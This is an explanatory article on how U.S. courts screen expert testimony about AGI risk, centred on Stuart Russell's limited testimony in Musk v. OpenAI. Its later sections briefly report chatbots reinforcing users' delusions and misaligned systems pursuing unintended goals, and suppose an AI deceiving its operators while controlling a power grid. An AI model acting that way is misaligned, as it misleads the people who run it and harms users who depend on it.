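# Expert testimony in court about the risks of artificial general intelligence

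## What is an expert witness, and what must an opinion pass before a jury hears it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a very broad range of tasks, though there is no agreed test for it. Lawsuits have begun to raise the question of how dangerous AGI would be, and a court that hears one must decide what witnesses may tell a jury about a system nobody has built. American courts have no special rule for this testimony, so they apply the ordinary law of expert evidence. The leading cases under that law concern injuries that had already happened, such as a cancer or a fatal car crash.

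The Federal Rules of Evidence govern expert testimony in federal courts. Congress enacted the rules in 1975, and the Supreme Court has amended them many times since, according to the historical note in the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025). An advisory committee writes notes on the purpose of each amendment, and judges rely on those notes when applying the rules.

A fact witness testifies to what he or she saw, did, said or believed. An expert witness may also give opinions, because of knowledge or experience that jurors lack. The committee's notes printed with the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023) follow a Tennessee case in saying that a fact witness reasons in ways familiar from everyday life, while an expert reasons in ways that only specialists can master. A fact witness with some experience may say that a stain looked like blood, but only an expert may say that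 bruising around the eyes points to an injured skull. By the same test, an engineer may testify as a fact witness that her company skipped a safety check. If she adds that the omission makes some future system likely to escape human control, she is giving an expert opinion and must meet the conditions for one.

### From written report to verdict

In a federal civil case, the expert usually starts by submitting a written report, which must state every opinion he or she will give, with the reasons and the facts or data behind it. The expert generally may not add opinions or support later that the report left out, unless the omission was harmless or had a good excuse. Opposing lawyers can then question the expert under oath at a deposition before the trial. If they find a weakness, they can ask the judge to exclude some or all of the opinion. This request is called a motion in limine, or a Daubert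 motion after the Supreme Court case that set the test for admitting expert testimony. The judge may hold a hearing and have the expert questioned again, but doesn't have to.

If the judge denies the motion, the expert testifies at trial, first on direct examination by the side that called them and then on cross-examination by the opponent. The committee sees good reasons never to use the word "expert" in front of the jury, so that the court does not seem to vouch for the witness. The jurors then weigh the testimony with the other evidence and reach a verdict.

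Many opinions never reach a jury. In *Engilis v. Monsanto Company*, Judge Christen (2025) described one that failed at the hearing. She wrote for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California. Peter Engilis had sprayed the weedkiller Roundup around his homes for 25 years and had developed a blood cancer. His expert, the oncologist Andrew Schneider, listed the possible causes, ruled out those he could and concluded that Roundup had caused the disease or contributed substantially to it. He ruled out obesity solely because a fact sheet of unclear origin marked Engilis "negative" for it.

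At the hearing, Monsanto's lawyer produced medical records showing that Engilis had a body mass index of about 33, above the obesity threshold of 30. Schneider conceded that he could not say whether Engilis was obese. He then argued that obesity does not cause this cancer, citing his 34 years of practice and an article he had found on Google the night before. None of this was in his report. The trial judge excluded the opinion. Engilis had no other evidence that Roundup had caused his own cancer, so the case ended without a trial, and the appeals court affirmed.

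### Rule 702 and the burden of proof

Rule 702 contains the conditions that Schneider's opinion failed. The witness must first have enough knowledge, skill, experience, training or education to count as an expert. The side offering the testimony must then show the judge that four things are more likely than not true:

- the expert's specialized knowledge will help the jury to understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
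- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the facts of the case.

The "facts" may be hypothetical ones, provided the evidence supports them, so an expert can answer a question that begins with "if".

"More likely than not" is easy to misread when the opinion is itself a probability. Suppose an expert puts the chance of some AI disaster at 5 percent. The side calling that expert must show that the expert probably reached that figure by a reliable method, which may be hard for such a number. It does not have to show that the disaster will probably happen, or even that 5 percent is the right figure. The committee quotes an appeals court as saying that reliability is a lower standard than correctness.

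The rule has stated the burden of proof only since December 2023, though the Supreme Court had recognized it thirty years earlier. Many courts had been letting juries decide whether an expert had a sufficient basis or had applied a method properly. The committee called those rulings incorrect and proposed the new wording to stop them. It also tightened the fourth condition to keep experts from claiming more than their method can support, a concern that came partly from forensic science. The committee's reporter recalls in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* that Eric Lander, who co-chaired a review of forensic testimony for the president's science advisers, asked whether the committee could "change a comma" in the rule as a pretext for a long note on reliability. The reporter said it could not, but the note to the eventual amendment warns forensic experts against claiming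 absolute certainty when their method is subjective.

Christen said that there is no presumption in favor of admitting expert testimony, although lawyers in California's federal courts had long quoted earlier Ninth Circuit decisions that described a "liberal thrust" in favor of admitting experts. The committee wrote in 2000 that exclusion was the exception in the cases it had reviewed, but this described past outcomes and does not lighten the burden on any particular witness.

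### How judges test reliability

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court gave trial judges a set of questions for deciding whether a scientific method is reliable, and the committee's notes list five. The first is whether anyone can test, or has tested, the expert's theory or technique, because outsiders need an objective way to challenge it. The second is whether it has been peer reviewed and published, which exposes it to people who may spot its flaws. The third is the technique's known or potential error rate. The fourth is whether there are standards that control how practitioners use the technique, and the fifth is whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it.

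A forecast about AGI will do badly on some of these questions, since nobody can know the error rate of a method for predicting an event that has never occurred. But the list is a guide, and failing one question does not automatically exclude an opinion. The notes in the U.S. Code add other considerations that courts have found useful. Judges give credit to opinions that grew out of research done independently of the lawsuit, which could help a researcher who was publishing on AI risk years before anyone sued. They also ask whether the expert's field is known to reach reliable results for the kind of opinion offered, which is much harder to show for long-range forecasts of technology.

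An expert's opinion can start from good studies and still be kept from the jury, as the Supreme Court's *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997) shows. Robert Joiner was an electrician in Georgia who had worked with his hands and arms in transformer fluid, some of it contaminated with industrial chemicals called PCBs. He developed lung cancer, and his experts blamed the PCBs together with his smoking. They relied partly on experiments in which infant mice developed cancer after massive, concentrated doses were injected into their abdomens or stomachs. The mice had a different cancer from Joiner's, and no study had found the same effect even in adult mice.

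The experts also cited four studies of people. In the first, researchers saw no grounds for linking lung cancer deaths at an Italian factory to exposure in the plant. In the second, the rise in deaths at a Monsanto plant was not statistically significant. The third concerned a mineral oil and did not mention PCBs, and the people in the fourth had also eaten toxic rice oil.

The Court accepted that trained experts often extrapolate from existing data. But a judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's own word, and may find "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered". Joiner's side argued that animal studies can support an expert opinion in general, but never explained why these studies supported this one. An AI expert who predicts how a far more capable system will behave from laboratory tests of a present-day model is also extrapolating,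 and needs to explain to the court why those tests support the prediction.

Under *Joiner*, appeals courts reverse a ruling on expert testimony only if the trial judge abused his or her discretion, whether the judge admitted the testimony or excluded it. Two judges could therefore rule differently on nearly the same testimony from an AI expert, and both rulings could survive appeal.

Some experts rely more on long practice than on studies. In *Kumho Tire Company, Ltd. v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court settled that the *Daubert* test applies to them too. A tire on a minivan had blown out, killing one passenger and injuring others. The family's expert, Dennis Carlson, had a master's degree in mechanical engineering and had worked at Michelin for ten years. When the tread of a worn tire separated, he looked for four signs of misuse, such as discolored sidewalls, and if he found fewer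 than two, he concluded that the tire had been defective. This tire was bald in places, had two badly repaired punctures and showed some trace of all four signs, but Carlson judged the traces too slight to count.

Carlson's deposition greatly weakened his testimony. He could not say whether the tire had traveled 10,000 miles or 50,000, yet he claimed he could detect fine differences in its wear. He had formed his initial view from photographs and first examined the tire itself on the morning of the deposition. The Supreme Court did not doubt that experienced people can learn a good deal from looking at a tire, but it questioned whether Carlson could use his two-sign rule to tell why this one had failed. There was no indication that anyone else in the industry used the rule. Experts must bring to court "the same level of intellectual rigor" that their field expects of them outside it. The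 justices added that the *Daubert* questions are flexible, and that general acceptance does not help show an opinion is reliable when the discipline itself is unreliable, as astrology is.

Experience can therefore support an opinion, but the witness has to explain how it leads to the conclusion and why it is enough. Christen applied this to Schneider, who had cited his 34 years of practice without describing them. She also observed that experience may count for more with a rare disease than with a common, well-studied one. This may help AI experts, since the literature on AGI is young and nobody has an AGI to study. They would still have to address the existing research, since the doctors in the rare-disease case she had in mind had used the available studies.

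### Fit, prejudice and hearsay

Sound testimony must also "fit" the case, meaning that there is a valid connection between what the expert knows and the question the jury has to answer. Suppose a customer sues a developer for breaking a contract to test its model before release. A careful forecast of when AGI will arrive does not fit that dispute, unless something in the contract depends on that date. An expert can meet this requirement without having studied the defendant. Experts have long taught juries general principles, such as how blood clots or how markets react to company reports, and left them to apply those principles to the case. The committee expressly preserved this practice. An AI researcher could likewise explain how developers train a model without having seen the one in the case.

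A judge may still exclude relevant and reliable evidence under Rule 403 if the danger of unfair prejudice, of confusing or misleading the jury, or of wasting time substantially outweighs the evidence's value as proof. Because the danger must substantially outweigh that value, the rule favors letting evidence in. Prejudice is unfair when evidence tempts jurors to decide on an improper basis, often an emotional one, rather than merely damaging one side's case. Talk of human extinction could plainly tempt jurors in this way.

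Rule 703 deals with what the expert has learned from other people. Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that what it says is true, and courts generally keep it from juries. Experts could hardly work without it. Doctors, for example, make life-and-death decisions based on nurses' reports and what patients say. The rule therefore lets experts base opinions on inadmissible material if others in their field would reasonably rely on the same kind. For opinion polls, the committee wanted judges to examine the pollsters' methods and worry less about hearsay, and the same approach would suit a survey of AI researchers.

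Under Rule 703, the side calling the expert may disclose such material to the jury only if its value in helping jurors judge the opinion substantially outweighs its prejudicial effect. This reverses the default in Rule 403, which favors admitting evidence, so jurors normally don't hear the material. The expert must also have their own opinion and cannot serve as a "conduit or transmitter" for what others have said. The judge in *Musk v. Altman* (also known as *Musk v. OpenAI*), Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, used that principle and Rule 403 together to exclude one of an AI safety expert's four opinions (*Pretrial Order No. 2*, Northern District of California, 2026).

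### The general-acceptance test in state courts

State courts follow their own rules of evidence, and some, including those of New York and Illinois, still use an older test from *Frye v. United States* (1923). Under *Frye*, admissibility depends mainly on whether the expert's method is generally accepted in its field. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court abandoned that test for federal courts and made acceptance one consideration among several. An AI expert whose method is used only by a recognized minority of scientists may therefore pass in federal court and fail under *Frye*, but federal court is riskier for one who applied an accepted method carelessly, because Rule 702 requires the judge to examine the application too. California still uses a general-acceptance test for new scientific techniques, and since the state supreme court's 2012 *Sargon* decision, its judges also screen expert opinions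 for speculation.

### Admissibility and weight

These rules all concern admissibility, which is whether the jury hears the opinion at all. Once the judge finds that an opinion probably meets the conditions, any remaining challenge concerns its weight, which is how much the jurors believe and rely on it. The difference between the two is often one of degree. If an expert has a sufficient basis but has not read every study, the gap is a matter of weight, and the opponent can raise it on cross-examination. Schneider's opinion was inadmissible because he had no real basis for a step his conclusion depended on.

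In *Daubert* the Supreme Court said that the proper ways to attack "shaky but admissible evidence" are cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful instructions on the burden of proof. Lawyers defending a weak expert often quote the phrase, but Christen pointed out that shaky evidence must still be admissible, and that a judge may not leave that check to the jury. If two experts both meet the standard, the judge does not choose between them. Both may testify, even if they contradict each other, and the jurors may accept all, part or none of each expert's testimony. A juror could believe an AI researcher's account of how present systems fail but give no credit to the same witness's forecast about later ones.

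## What did the court in Musk v. OpenAI allow an AI safety expert to say?

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, as a nonprofit in 2015. Musk provided most of its early money, left in 2018 and sued in August 2024. By the time of the trial in Oakland, he had two claims left, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. He claimed breach of charitable trust, meaning that the defendants had broken a duty to use OpenAI's assets for its charitable purposes, and unjust enrichment, meaning that they had kept gains they had no right to. He also accused Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI, of aiding the breach. OpenAI's nonprofit still exists, but Musk argued that the for-profit business had pushed it aside, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). The defense argued that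 nobody had promised OpenAI would stay a nonprofit forever and that Musk was trying to help xAI, the competing company he launched in 2023, according to Ortutay's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026).

Neither claim required Musk to prove that AI is dangerous, but the danger was the starting point of his lawyers' argument. They argued that the founders had set up a charity focused on AI safety, to counter Google DeepMind in the public interest, and that it had then abandoned that purpose in pursuit of money. Jurors who believed AI could do great harm would have more reason to care who controlled it and for what purpose than jurors who thought of it as ordinary software, who might see nothing strange in a nonprofit growing into a business. Musk's side therefore called Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a widely used AI textbook.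 He was the only expert at the trial to speak directly to AI technology, according to poweredbyai.app's *Elon Musk's only AI expert witness at the OpenAI trial* (2026).

### Russell's opinions and OpenAI's objections

Russell submitted a written report, and OpenAI asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to exclude his testimony under Rules 702 and 403. She ruled on March 25, 2026, in the Northern District of California's Pretrial Order No. 2, where she listed the four opinions as Russell had summarized them:

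- AI is a "powerful and transformative technology".
- AI carries substantial risks of misuse, systemic effects and malfunction unless investment and research improve our understanding of how it works and how to control it.
- Companies and governments have very strong incentives to build AGI in spite of the risks to safety.
- "Were the risks of AI not adequately addressed, they could become potentially catastrophic."

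The catastrophe opinion contains no number, but Russell's report cited probabilities that AI would cause human extinction. Much of the later argument was about those probabilities.

OpenAI did not dispute Russell's academic credentials. Its lawyers argued that his testimony was irrelevant because he had no opinion on OpenAI's own safety practices. They said his opinion on incentives rested on "nothing more than Russell's say-so" and an anonymous news article. They called his opinion on catastrophe "speculative and unreliable", and objected that the extinction probabilities came entirely from unsourced hearsay that he had not analyzed.

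The two sides argued the motion at a pretrial hearing on March 13. Gonzalez Rogers said that she would probably let Russell testify, Local News Matters reported. OpenAI's lawyer then asked her to at least stop him from telling jurors that AGI could be an existential risk. The lawyer argued that this would be unscientific, and also prejudicial because jurors might start to worry about themselves and their families. Gonzalez Rogers agreed to look at that issue again before ruling.

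### Why three of the opinions survived

Gonzalez Rogers found Russell qualified to give opinions on AI's transformative power, its risks and the incentives behind it. She noted that he had studied AI for nearly fifty years and had published extensively on it, including on safety.

The judge also rejected OpenAI's more serious objection, that Russell had not studied OpenAI. She wrote that he could still help jurors decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments to Musk by pursuing profit, and that AI's power and potential risks were "directly related to Musk's theory of the case". Courts have long let experts teach general principles that jurors then apply. She didn't explain how the principles would apply here, but the connection is fairly easy to reconstruct. If AI is dangerous unless people put money and effort into controlling it, and companies are under strong pressure to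 press on regardless, then a charity formed to resist that pressure gives up something important when it starts to pursue profit. Other witnesses would have to show that OpenAI had done so. After Russell testified, eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026) observed that he had stopped short of the central legal question. That is fair, but under the general-principles practice it affects how much his testimony helped Musk, not whether jurors could hear it.

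The judge wrote, with little explanation, that Russell's opinions were not unfairly prejudicial "when Musk has independently pursued his own for-profit AI company". She probably meant that the testimony would count against both sides, since a juror who learned from Russell that profit-seeking AI companies take risks with safety could apply that to Musk's xAI as easily as to OpenAI. Jurors would know about xAI because she had refused elsewhere in the order to keep it out of the trial.

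She accepted Russell's opinion about incentives mainly because of his experience. She cited his work on AI safety policy, his co-founding of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and a 2010 Ninth Circuit decision in which the court accepted forty years' experience in an industry as a sufficient basis for an expert's testimony. She also noted that Russell had cited evidence of massive private investment in AI.

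This is the least well-supported part of the ruling. Russell is a computer scientist, and the motives of companies and governments are at least as much a subject for economists and political scientists. Under *Kumho Tire*, a witness who relies on experience should explain how it leads to the conclusion, and Gonzalez Rogers listed Russell's experience without explaining how it led to his opinion. The investment evidence does support the part of Russell's opinion about companies, since investors rarely commit such sums without expecting a large return. For the part about governments, she could cite only his policy work. Still, his opinion is not controversial, and OpenAI could have cross-examined him on any weakness in it.

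### Why the catastrophe opinion fell

The order and the press account of the March hearing conflict over whose probabilities Russell was using. According to Local News Matters, OpenAI's lawyer told the judge that Russell himself had determined a risk of 1 to 3 percent each year over a ten-year period. If the risk stayed constant, that would come to roughly 10 to 26 percent over the decade, and OpenAI did not want jurors to hear it. Musk's lawyers gave no figure and said that industry leaders' estimates served only to support the view that such a risk exists.

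In Pretrial Order No. 2, by contrast, Gonzalez Rogers wrote that Musk had confirmed at the hearing that Russell did not adopt the probabilities as his own opinion. OpenAI's lawyer may have credited Russell with a range that he had only quoted, or Russell may have once endorsed the range and Musk's lawyers chose not to defend it. The order contains no figures, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. It is still better evidence of her decision than the news report, and she based that decision on the probabilities being other people's estimates.

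The judge excluded the numbers because the expert was only passing on other people's estimates. She wrote that an expert cannot be "a conduit or transmitter for testimonial hearsay", quoting *United States v. Shih*, a 2023 Ninth Circuit decision in a criminal case about semiconductor exports to China. The word "testimonial" comes from criminal defendants' constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them. That right does not apply in a civil case like Musk's, and a technology executive who guesses at the odds of extinction in an interview is not testifying against anyone. But Rule 703 leads to much the same result, since a lawyer cannot usefully cross-examine an expert about estimates he has merely passed on.

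Gonzalez Rogers made a similar distinction between two newspaper articles in the same order. Musk wanted to use deposition testimony from two former OpenAI board members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The judge excluded passages in which McCauley had responded to quotations from a *Wall Street Journal* article that neither woman had written. She allowed the passages about an *Economist* article on AI regulation because the two women had written it. Unlike Russell, Toner and McCauley were fact witnesses, but in both rulings it mattered whether the person under oath could explain and defend the statement.

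Russell could have avoided the conduit objection by adopting the probabilities as his own, but he would then have had to show under Rule 702 that he had reached them by a reliable method, which might have been harder. His other option was to drop the numbers and defend the catastrophe opinion on different evidence. Musk's lawyers later tried something like this.

Gonzalez Rogers also relied on Rule 403, finding that the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed the opinion's value as proof "to the extent it relies on unsupported assertions of such probabilities". Jurors can mistake a guess for a measurement when it is given as a percentage, and an estimate of their own chance of dying is unusually hard to set aside. The judge then granted OpenAI's motion on the whole catastrophe opinion.

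The judge did not write that the fear of extinction is unfounded, or that nobody can give a reliable opinion about an event that has never happened. She also did not treat novelty as disqualifying elsewhere in the order, where she admitted Musk's damages expert despite the objection that he used no accepted method.

### The argument on April 30

Musk's lawyers expected to call Russell on April 30, Musk's third day on the witness stand. Gonzalez Rogers did not allow sidebars, the whispered conferences that lawyers hold at the judge's bench out of the jury's hearing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026) required lawyers to raise such issues at 8:00 a.m., before the jurors came in. The lawyers used that time on April 30 to argue about a slide.

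Steven Molo, one of Musk's lawyers, had prepared the slide for Russell's testimony, and it referred to the risk of a catastrophic event. OpenAI objected that this violated the March ruling. Molo replied that the judge had barred only numerical estimates of the likelihood of extinction, and that Russell could still refer to the risk, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The judge disagreed and said Russell could not discuss anything about a catastrophic or extinction event.

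The public learned of this exchange from reporters in the room, because the court's live audio stream did not begin until May 4 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Musk v. Altman trial*, 2026). The reporters' accounts agree on the outcome but differ in wording and somewhat in scope. Ortutay, who covered the trial for the Associated Press, wrote that Gonzalez Rogers told both sides not to discuss the dangers of AI to humanity at any point in the trial, which is much broader than a limit on one expert. Taken literally, that instruction would also have covered some of the risks in the opinion she had admitted, so she probably meant dangers to humanity as a whole.

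The judge's main explanation was that the jury had a different question to decide. According to Ortutay, she said, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," and added that a federal court might hold such a trial one day. She would not let this one get "sidetracked".

According to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026), Musk's lawyer, Molo, protested that it was "more than a little ironic" to keep jurors from understanding risks that scientists accept as real when OpenAI presented itself as a company trying to prevent them. "We all could die because of AI," he said, adding that many experts around the world shared this view. The judge replied that she believed he might believe it. She also found it ironic that Musk was building a company in the same field despite the risks, and suspected that plenty of people would not want to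 put humanity's future in his hands.

NTD reported two remarks by the judge that are hard to reconcile with the rules of evidence. She told Molo that Russell could "testify to the risks I've found credible", but credibility is normally for the jurors to judge. She may have meant the opinions she had admitted, since in March she had made no finding that catastrophe was not credible. She also said she did not want the issue exploited in her courtroom "for the world to see", but how a trial looks from outside is not a factor under Rule 403.

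Pretrial Order No. 1 required lawyers to warn their witnesses about the judge's rulings, and the judge could strike all the testimony of a witness who violated one. If Russell had mentioned extinction even in passing, Musk might have lost the three opinions that Russell was allowed to give. However, under Pretrial Order No. 2, if one side "opens the door" by raising a subject, the other may ask the judge, out of the jury's hearing, to reconsider what she excluded. If an OpenAI witness had told jurors that AGI could never cause a catastrophe, Musk's lawyers could have asked to let Russell respond. They could also have asked to use the excluded material to impeach a witness (attack the witness's credibility).

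### Who read the March order correctly?

Molo could find a good deal of support in Gonzalez Rogers's reasoning in Pretrial Order No. 2. She objected there to probabilities borrowed from others. The hearsay rule she quoted applies to other people's statements, and a slide that calls catastrophe possible need not contain any. She found the opinion prejudicial only "to the extent" that it relied on those probabilities. She had also admitted the opinion on misuse, systemic effects and malfunction, and those categories don't limit how bad a malfunction might be.

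The judge's order supports her own reading better than Molo's. She granted the motion on the catastrophe opinion and made no exception for a version without numbers. When she split a ruling in that order, as with the deposition passages about the two articles, she explained how. More importantly, Russell's wording of the opinion contained no numbers, so on Molo's reading he could have repeated the excluded sentence word for word on the stand.

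So Gonzalez Rogers was right about what she had excluded, but her written reasons justified only part of the exclusion. They explain why Russell could not tell jurors that industry leaders put the chance of extinction at some percentage, but not why he could not draw on his own research to describe, without a figure, how a loss of control over AI might become catastrophic. Excluding that testimony depended on the reason she gave on April 30, that the subject lay outside the case.

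This is in tension with her finding in March that AI's potential risks were directly related to Musk's theory. The two positions are compatible if relevance is a matter of degree. Jurors had to understand that AI carries serious risks to follow Musk's story, but they did not have to decide whether the worst of those risks could come true. In several other parts of the order, Gonzalez Rogers refused to allow a "mini-trial" on OpenAI's negotiations with two state attorneys general, a law firm's investigation into Altman's dismissal, or the fine print of xAI's articles of incorporation. She had not used that term about Russell, but "sidetracked" expresses the same concern.

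Avoiding confusion is a better justification for limiting testimony about extinction than saving time. Jurors who have just heard that AI might kill everyone could start to treat their verdict as a vote on how to prevent it. Saving time cannot have been the main reason, because Musk and OpenAI each had 24 hours to present their case, and time spent on extinction would have come out of Musk's share. The judge also refused to stop OpenAI from calling three experts whose testimony Musk considered repetitive, because neither party could dictate how the other used its time.

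Whether the judge was right to exclude the subject depends on what Musk needed to prove. A donor who gives money to fight a disease can object if the charity spends it on something else, without having to prove how many people the disease would kill. Similarly, Musk could try to show that OpenAI's founders had feared AGI and promised to develop it for the public benefit. Emails and fact witnesses can establish what the founders feared and promised, whether or not the fear was justified. Russell had no part in those events, so he could testify only about whether the fear was justified.

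Musk's lawyers had a reasonable answer to this. The scale of the danger makes it more believable that the founders meant their promises, and it makes breaking them look worse. But jurors had other evidence of what the founders feared, including Musk's own testimony. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) reports that he used his first two days of testimony to repeat his fear that AI could kill everyone. Russell could have added scientific authority to that fear. This would have helped Musk a little on the legal question but might have affected the jurors much more, an imbalance that Rule 403 exists to prevent.

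The order does not define "catastrophic", and none of the reporters mentioned a definition, which made the limit hard to apply. Russell could have discussed an AI system that deceives the people who run it, because that would be a malfunction. But if a lawyer had then asked what would happen if such a system controlled a power grid, an honest answer might have gone beyond what the court allowed.

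### Which of the judge's reasons would apply in another case?

A trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, even in the same court, though they may find it persuasive. Some of the reasons for this ruling should persuade them more than others.

The objection to repeating other people's probability estimates would carry over most easily to other cases, because it has nothing to do with charities or OpenAI. An expert in any federal court who repeats such estimates without adopting or analyzing them will face it. It is also the easiest objection to avoid, because it doesn't apply to experts who describe a danger without giving a probability, or to those who can explain how they worked out their own estimate. Experts who give their own estimate do have to satisfy Rule 702.

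The finding of unfair prejudice is much less likely to carry over to other cases. Another judge would apply the same test but would have to weigh the testimony's value as evidence against the risk of prejudice again. Testimony about catastrophe is far more valuable as evidence in a lawsuit about whether a company's system might cause one, and the risk of prejudice is lower without a jury. Even in Musk's case, the jury was advisory, so its verdict guided Gonzalez Rogers but did not bind her, according to AI Law Wiki. That should have reduced the harm that frightened jurors could do, though a judge who asks for a jury's advice presumably wants it to be based on the claims rather than on fear.

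The judge's view that catastrophe lay outside the case depends entirely on the claims being tried. A defendant in another charity or contract dispute could cite it if someone tried to raise extinction as background. It would not apply in a lawsuit about the danger itself. She acknowledged this when she told the lawyers that a court might hold such a trial one day.

### Did OpenAI contradict itself?

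OpenAI's motion against Russell drew criticism outside the courtroom, mostly for its language. OpenAI's lawyers called him a "prominent AI doomer" who had "made a career giving public lectures warning that AI might kill off humanity". They described his views as "dystopian", "speculative" and "alarmist", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*.

The Midas Project, a civil society organization, accused OpenAI of a double standard. In 2023 Altman and Russell had both signed a statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and in 2015 Altman had predicted that AI would most likely "lead to the end of the world". The group also noted that OpenAI's lawyers had dismissed the idea of an AI race at the expense of safety as irrelevant to the case, although OpenAI had written the same concern into its charter. The Midas Project had publicly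 criticized OpenAI's restructuring, and during the lawsuit OpenAI had served it with a sweeping subpoena for its communications with journalists, lawmakers and former OpenAI employees. It is therefore not a neutral observer, but anyone can check the statements it relies on.

OpenAI can reasonably defend asking the judge to exclude Russell. Altman could believe the 2023 statement he signed, which said the risk deserves attention, and still object to a witness who repeated probabilities he had not analyzed. Gonzalez Rogers accepted that objection. Lawyers routinely oppose testimony whose conclusion their client might share, because the rules of evidence concern how a witness reached a conclusion and what the jury needs to know.

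This defense does not cover the insults. "Speculative" is an ordinary complaint about an expert's method, but "dystopian" and "alarmist" are complaints about the conclusion, and OpenAI's chief executive had publicly endorsed much the same conclusion. The argument about an AI race is even harder to defend. Musk claimed that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purposes, and a charter is an obvious place to look for them. If OpenAI's founding commitments included a concern about racing, the pressure on companies to race was relevant, and Gonzalez Rogers admitted Russell's opinion on it.

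Musk was open to a similar charge of inconsistency. OpenAI's position was that he had been fine with a for-profit OpenAI while he thought he could control it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), and the judge herself had remarked on xAI. Inconsistency can be useful on cross-examination, though it doesn't affect whether Russell's method was sound. The hearsay rule would not have stopped Musk's lawyers from offering Altman's warnings against him, since a party's own statements are not hearsay when the opponent offers them. After April 30, though, lawyers would probably have needed the judge's permission before asking Altman about extinction.

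## What did the jurors in that case hear about AI risk, and from whom?

Stuart Russell testified on Monday, May 4, 2026. Musk's lawyers had 30 minutes to question him and used about 20 of them for a general survey of AI's dangers, according to *Individual vs. systemic risk* (2026), a post from The Verge's live coverage. The jurors also heard about AI from two men who did not testify as experts. Musk had already told them that AI would soon be smarter than any human, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave them his own estimate of how close AGI was.

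### Russell's testimony

Russell started with harms that AI already causes to individuals. He said algorithmic discrimination, in which software treats some groups of people worse than others, was "much more widespread" than people expect. He described chatbots that reinforce a user's delusions, such as the belief that Vladimir Putin is an alien. According to Ortutay and O'Brien's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026), he also spoke of emotional attachments that lead some users into psychosis.

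He then turned to threats on a "societal scale". Local News Matters reported that these included very high unemployment, the rapid spread of disinformation, and powerful tools that let "people with evil intent" do more damage. According to poweredbyai.app, he also mentioned misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. In the press accounts, this is the closest he came to discussing the loss of human control, the subject of much of his own work. The judge had barred him from discussing catastrophe or extinction.

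Russell helped Musk most with his argument about competition. He told the jurors that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage, and that its lead would keep growing. A handful of companies could come to "control a majority of economic activity on the planet". With so much to win, each company wants to be first, and safety may become "a secondary consideration". He said that making AI safe is also "an unsolved scientific problem", and that until someone solves it and guardrails are in place, "each company feels that it needs to be in this race". He concluded that pursuing AGI is in tension with keeping it safe.

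eWeek pointed to a RAND report from December 2025 that reached a similar conclusion. The report modeled the competition for AGI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. The weakest step in Russell's version is probably the claim that the lead keeps growing, because rivals often catch up with the first company in a market. None of the reporters recorded his reasons for expecting AGI to be different.

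Even if every step is right, the argument shows that racing is dangerous, which is not quite what Musk needed. A nonprofit determined to build AGI first would be in the same race. Russell's written opinion on incentives covered governments as well as companies, and governments don't race for profit. He also wrote, in his opinion on risk, that AI would remain dangerous "without investment", which OpenAI could use to support its case. Jurors could have believed Russell and also accepted Altman's testimony the following week, reported in Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI.

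### What OpenAI's lawyers kept out

Russell said that computer science students were already having trouble finding work and that he expected the trend to accelerate. As he continued, OpenAI's lawyer objected that this was speculative, and Gonzalez Rogers asked Musk's lawyer to move on. Musk's lawyer then asked about jobs again, OpenAI objected again, and the judge sustained the objection.

The judge had admitted Russell's opinion on "systemic effects" in March, and mass unemployment is an obvious example. But a pretrial ruling doesn't cover everything an expert might say on an approved topic. The objection was strongest on how fast employers will replace people with AI, because that is a question about the labor market and Russell's expertise is in what AI systems can do. The jurors still heard him name unemployment as a risk, but not the details or his prediction about the pace.

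Russell then discussed cyberattacks and mentioned Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability. OpenAI's lawyer had the remark struck from the record as outside the scope of Russell's testimony. "Scope" probably referred to Russell's written report, because an expert generally may not add to the report at trial. That rule is a problem for AI experts, whose reports go out of date within months.

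### Cross-examination and the fee

OpenAI's lawyers spent much of the cross-examination establishing that Russell had not assessed OpenAI's corporate structure or safety policies. Gonzalez Rogers had already decided that this was no reason to exclude him, so the point now concerned how much weight the jurors should give his testimony. It was a good point, because a juror could accept everything Russell said about the industry and still not know whether OpenAI was more or less careful than other companies in it.

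The lawyers also turned his argument against Musk. One of them put it to Russell that Tesla was trying to develop AGI and asked whether Musk therefore faced the same financial incentives. Russell wasn't sure that the premise was true, but he answered that "if that hypothesis is correct, then, yes". (Local News Matters names the questioner as Robert Kry. He was one of Musk's own lawyers, so this is probably a mistake.)

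Tesla was an odd example to choose, because Musk had testified that it was not currently working on AGI, though he had posted online that it would be one of the companies to build AGI. xAI would have been a simpler example. Lopatto and Robertson (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, reported that Musk described xAI as one of several companies working toward AGI and agreed that the profit motive was a safety issue there too. OpenAI therefore already had the concession from Musk when Russell, Musk's own expert, also agreed.

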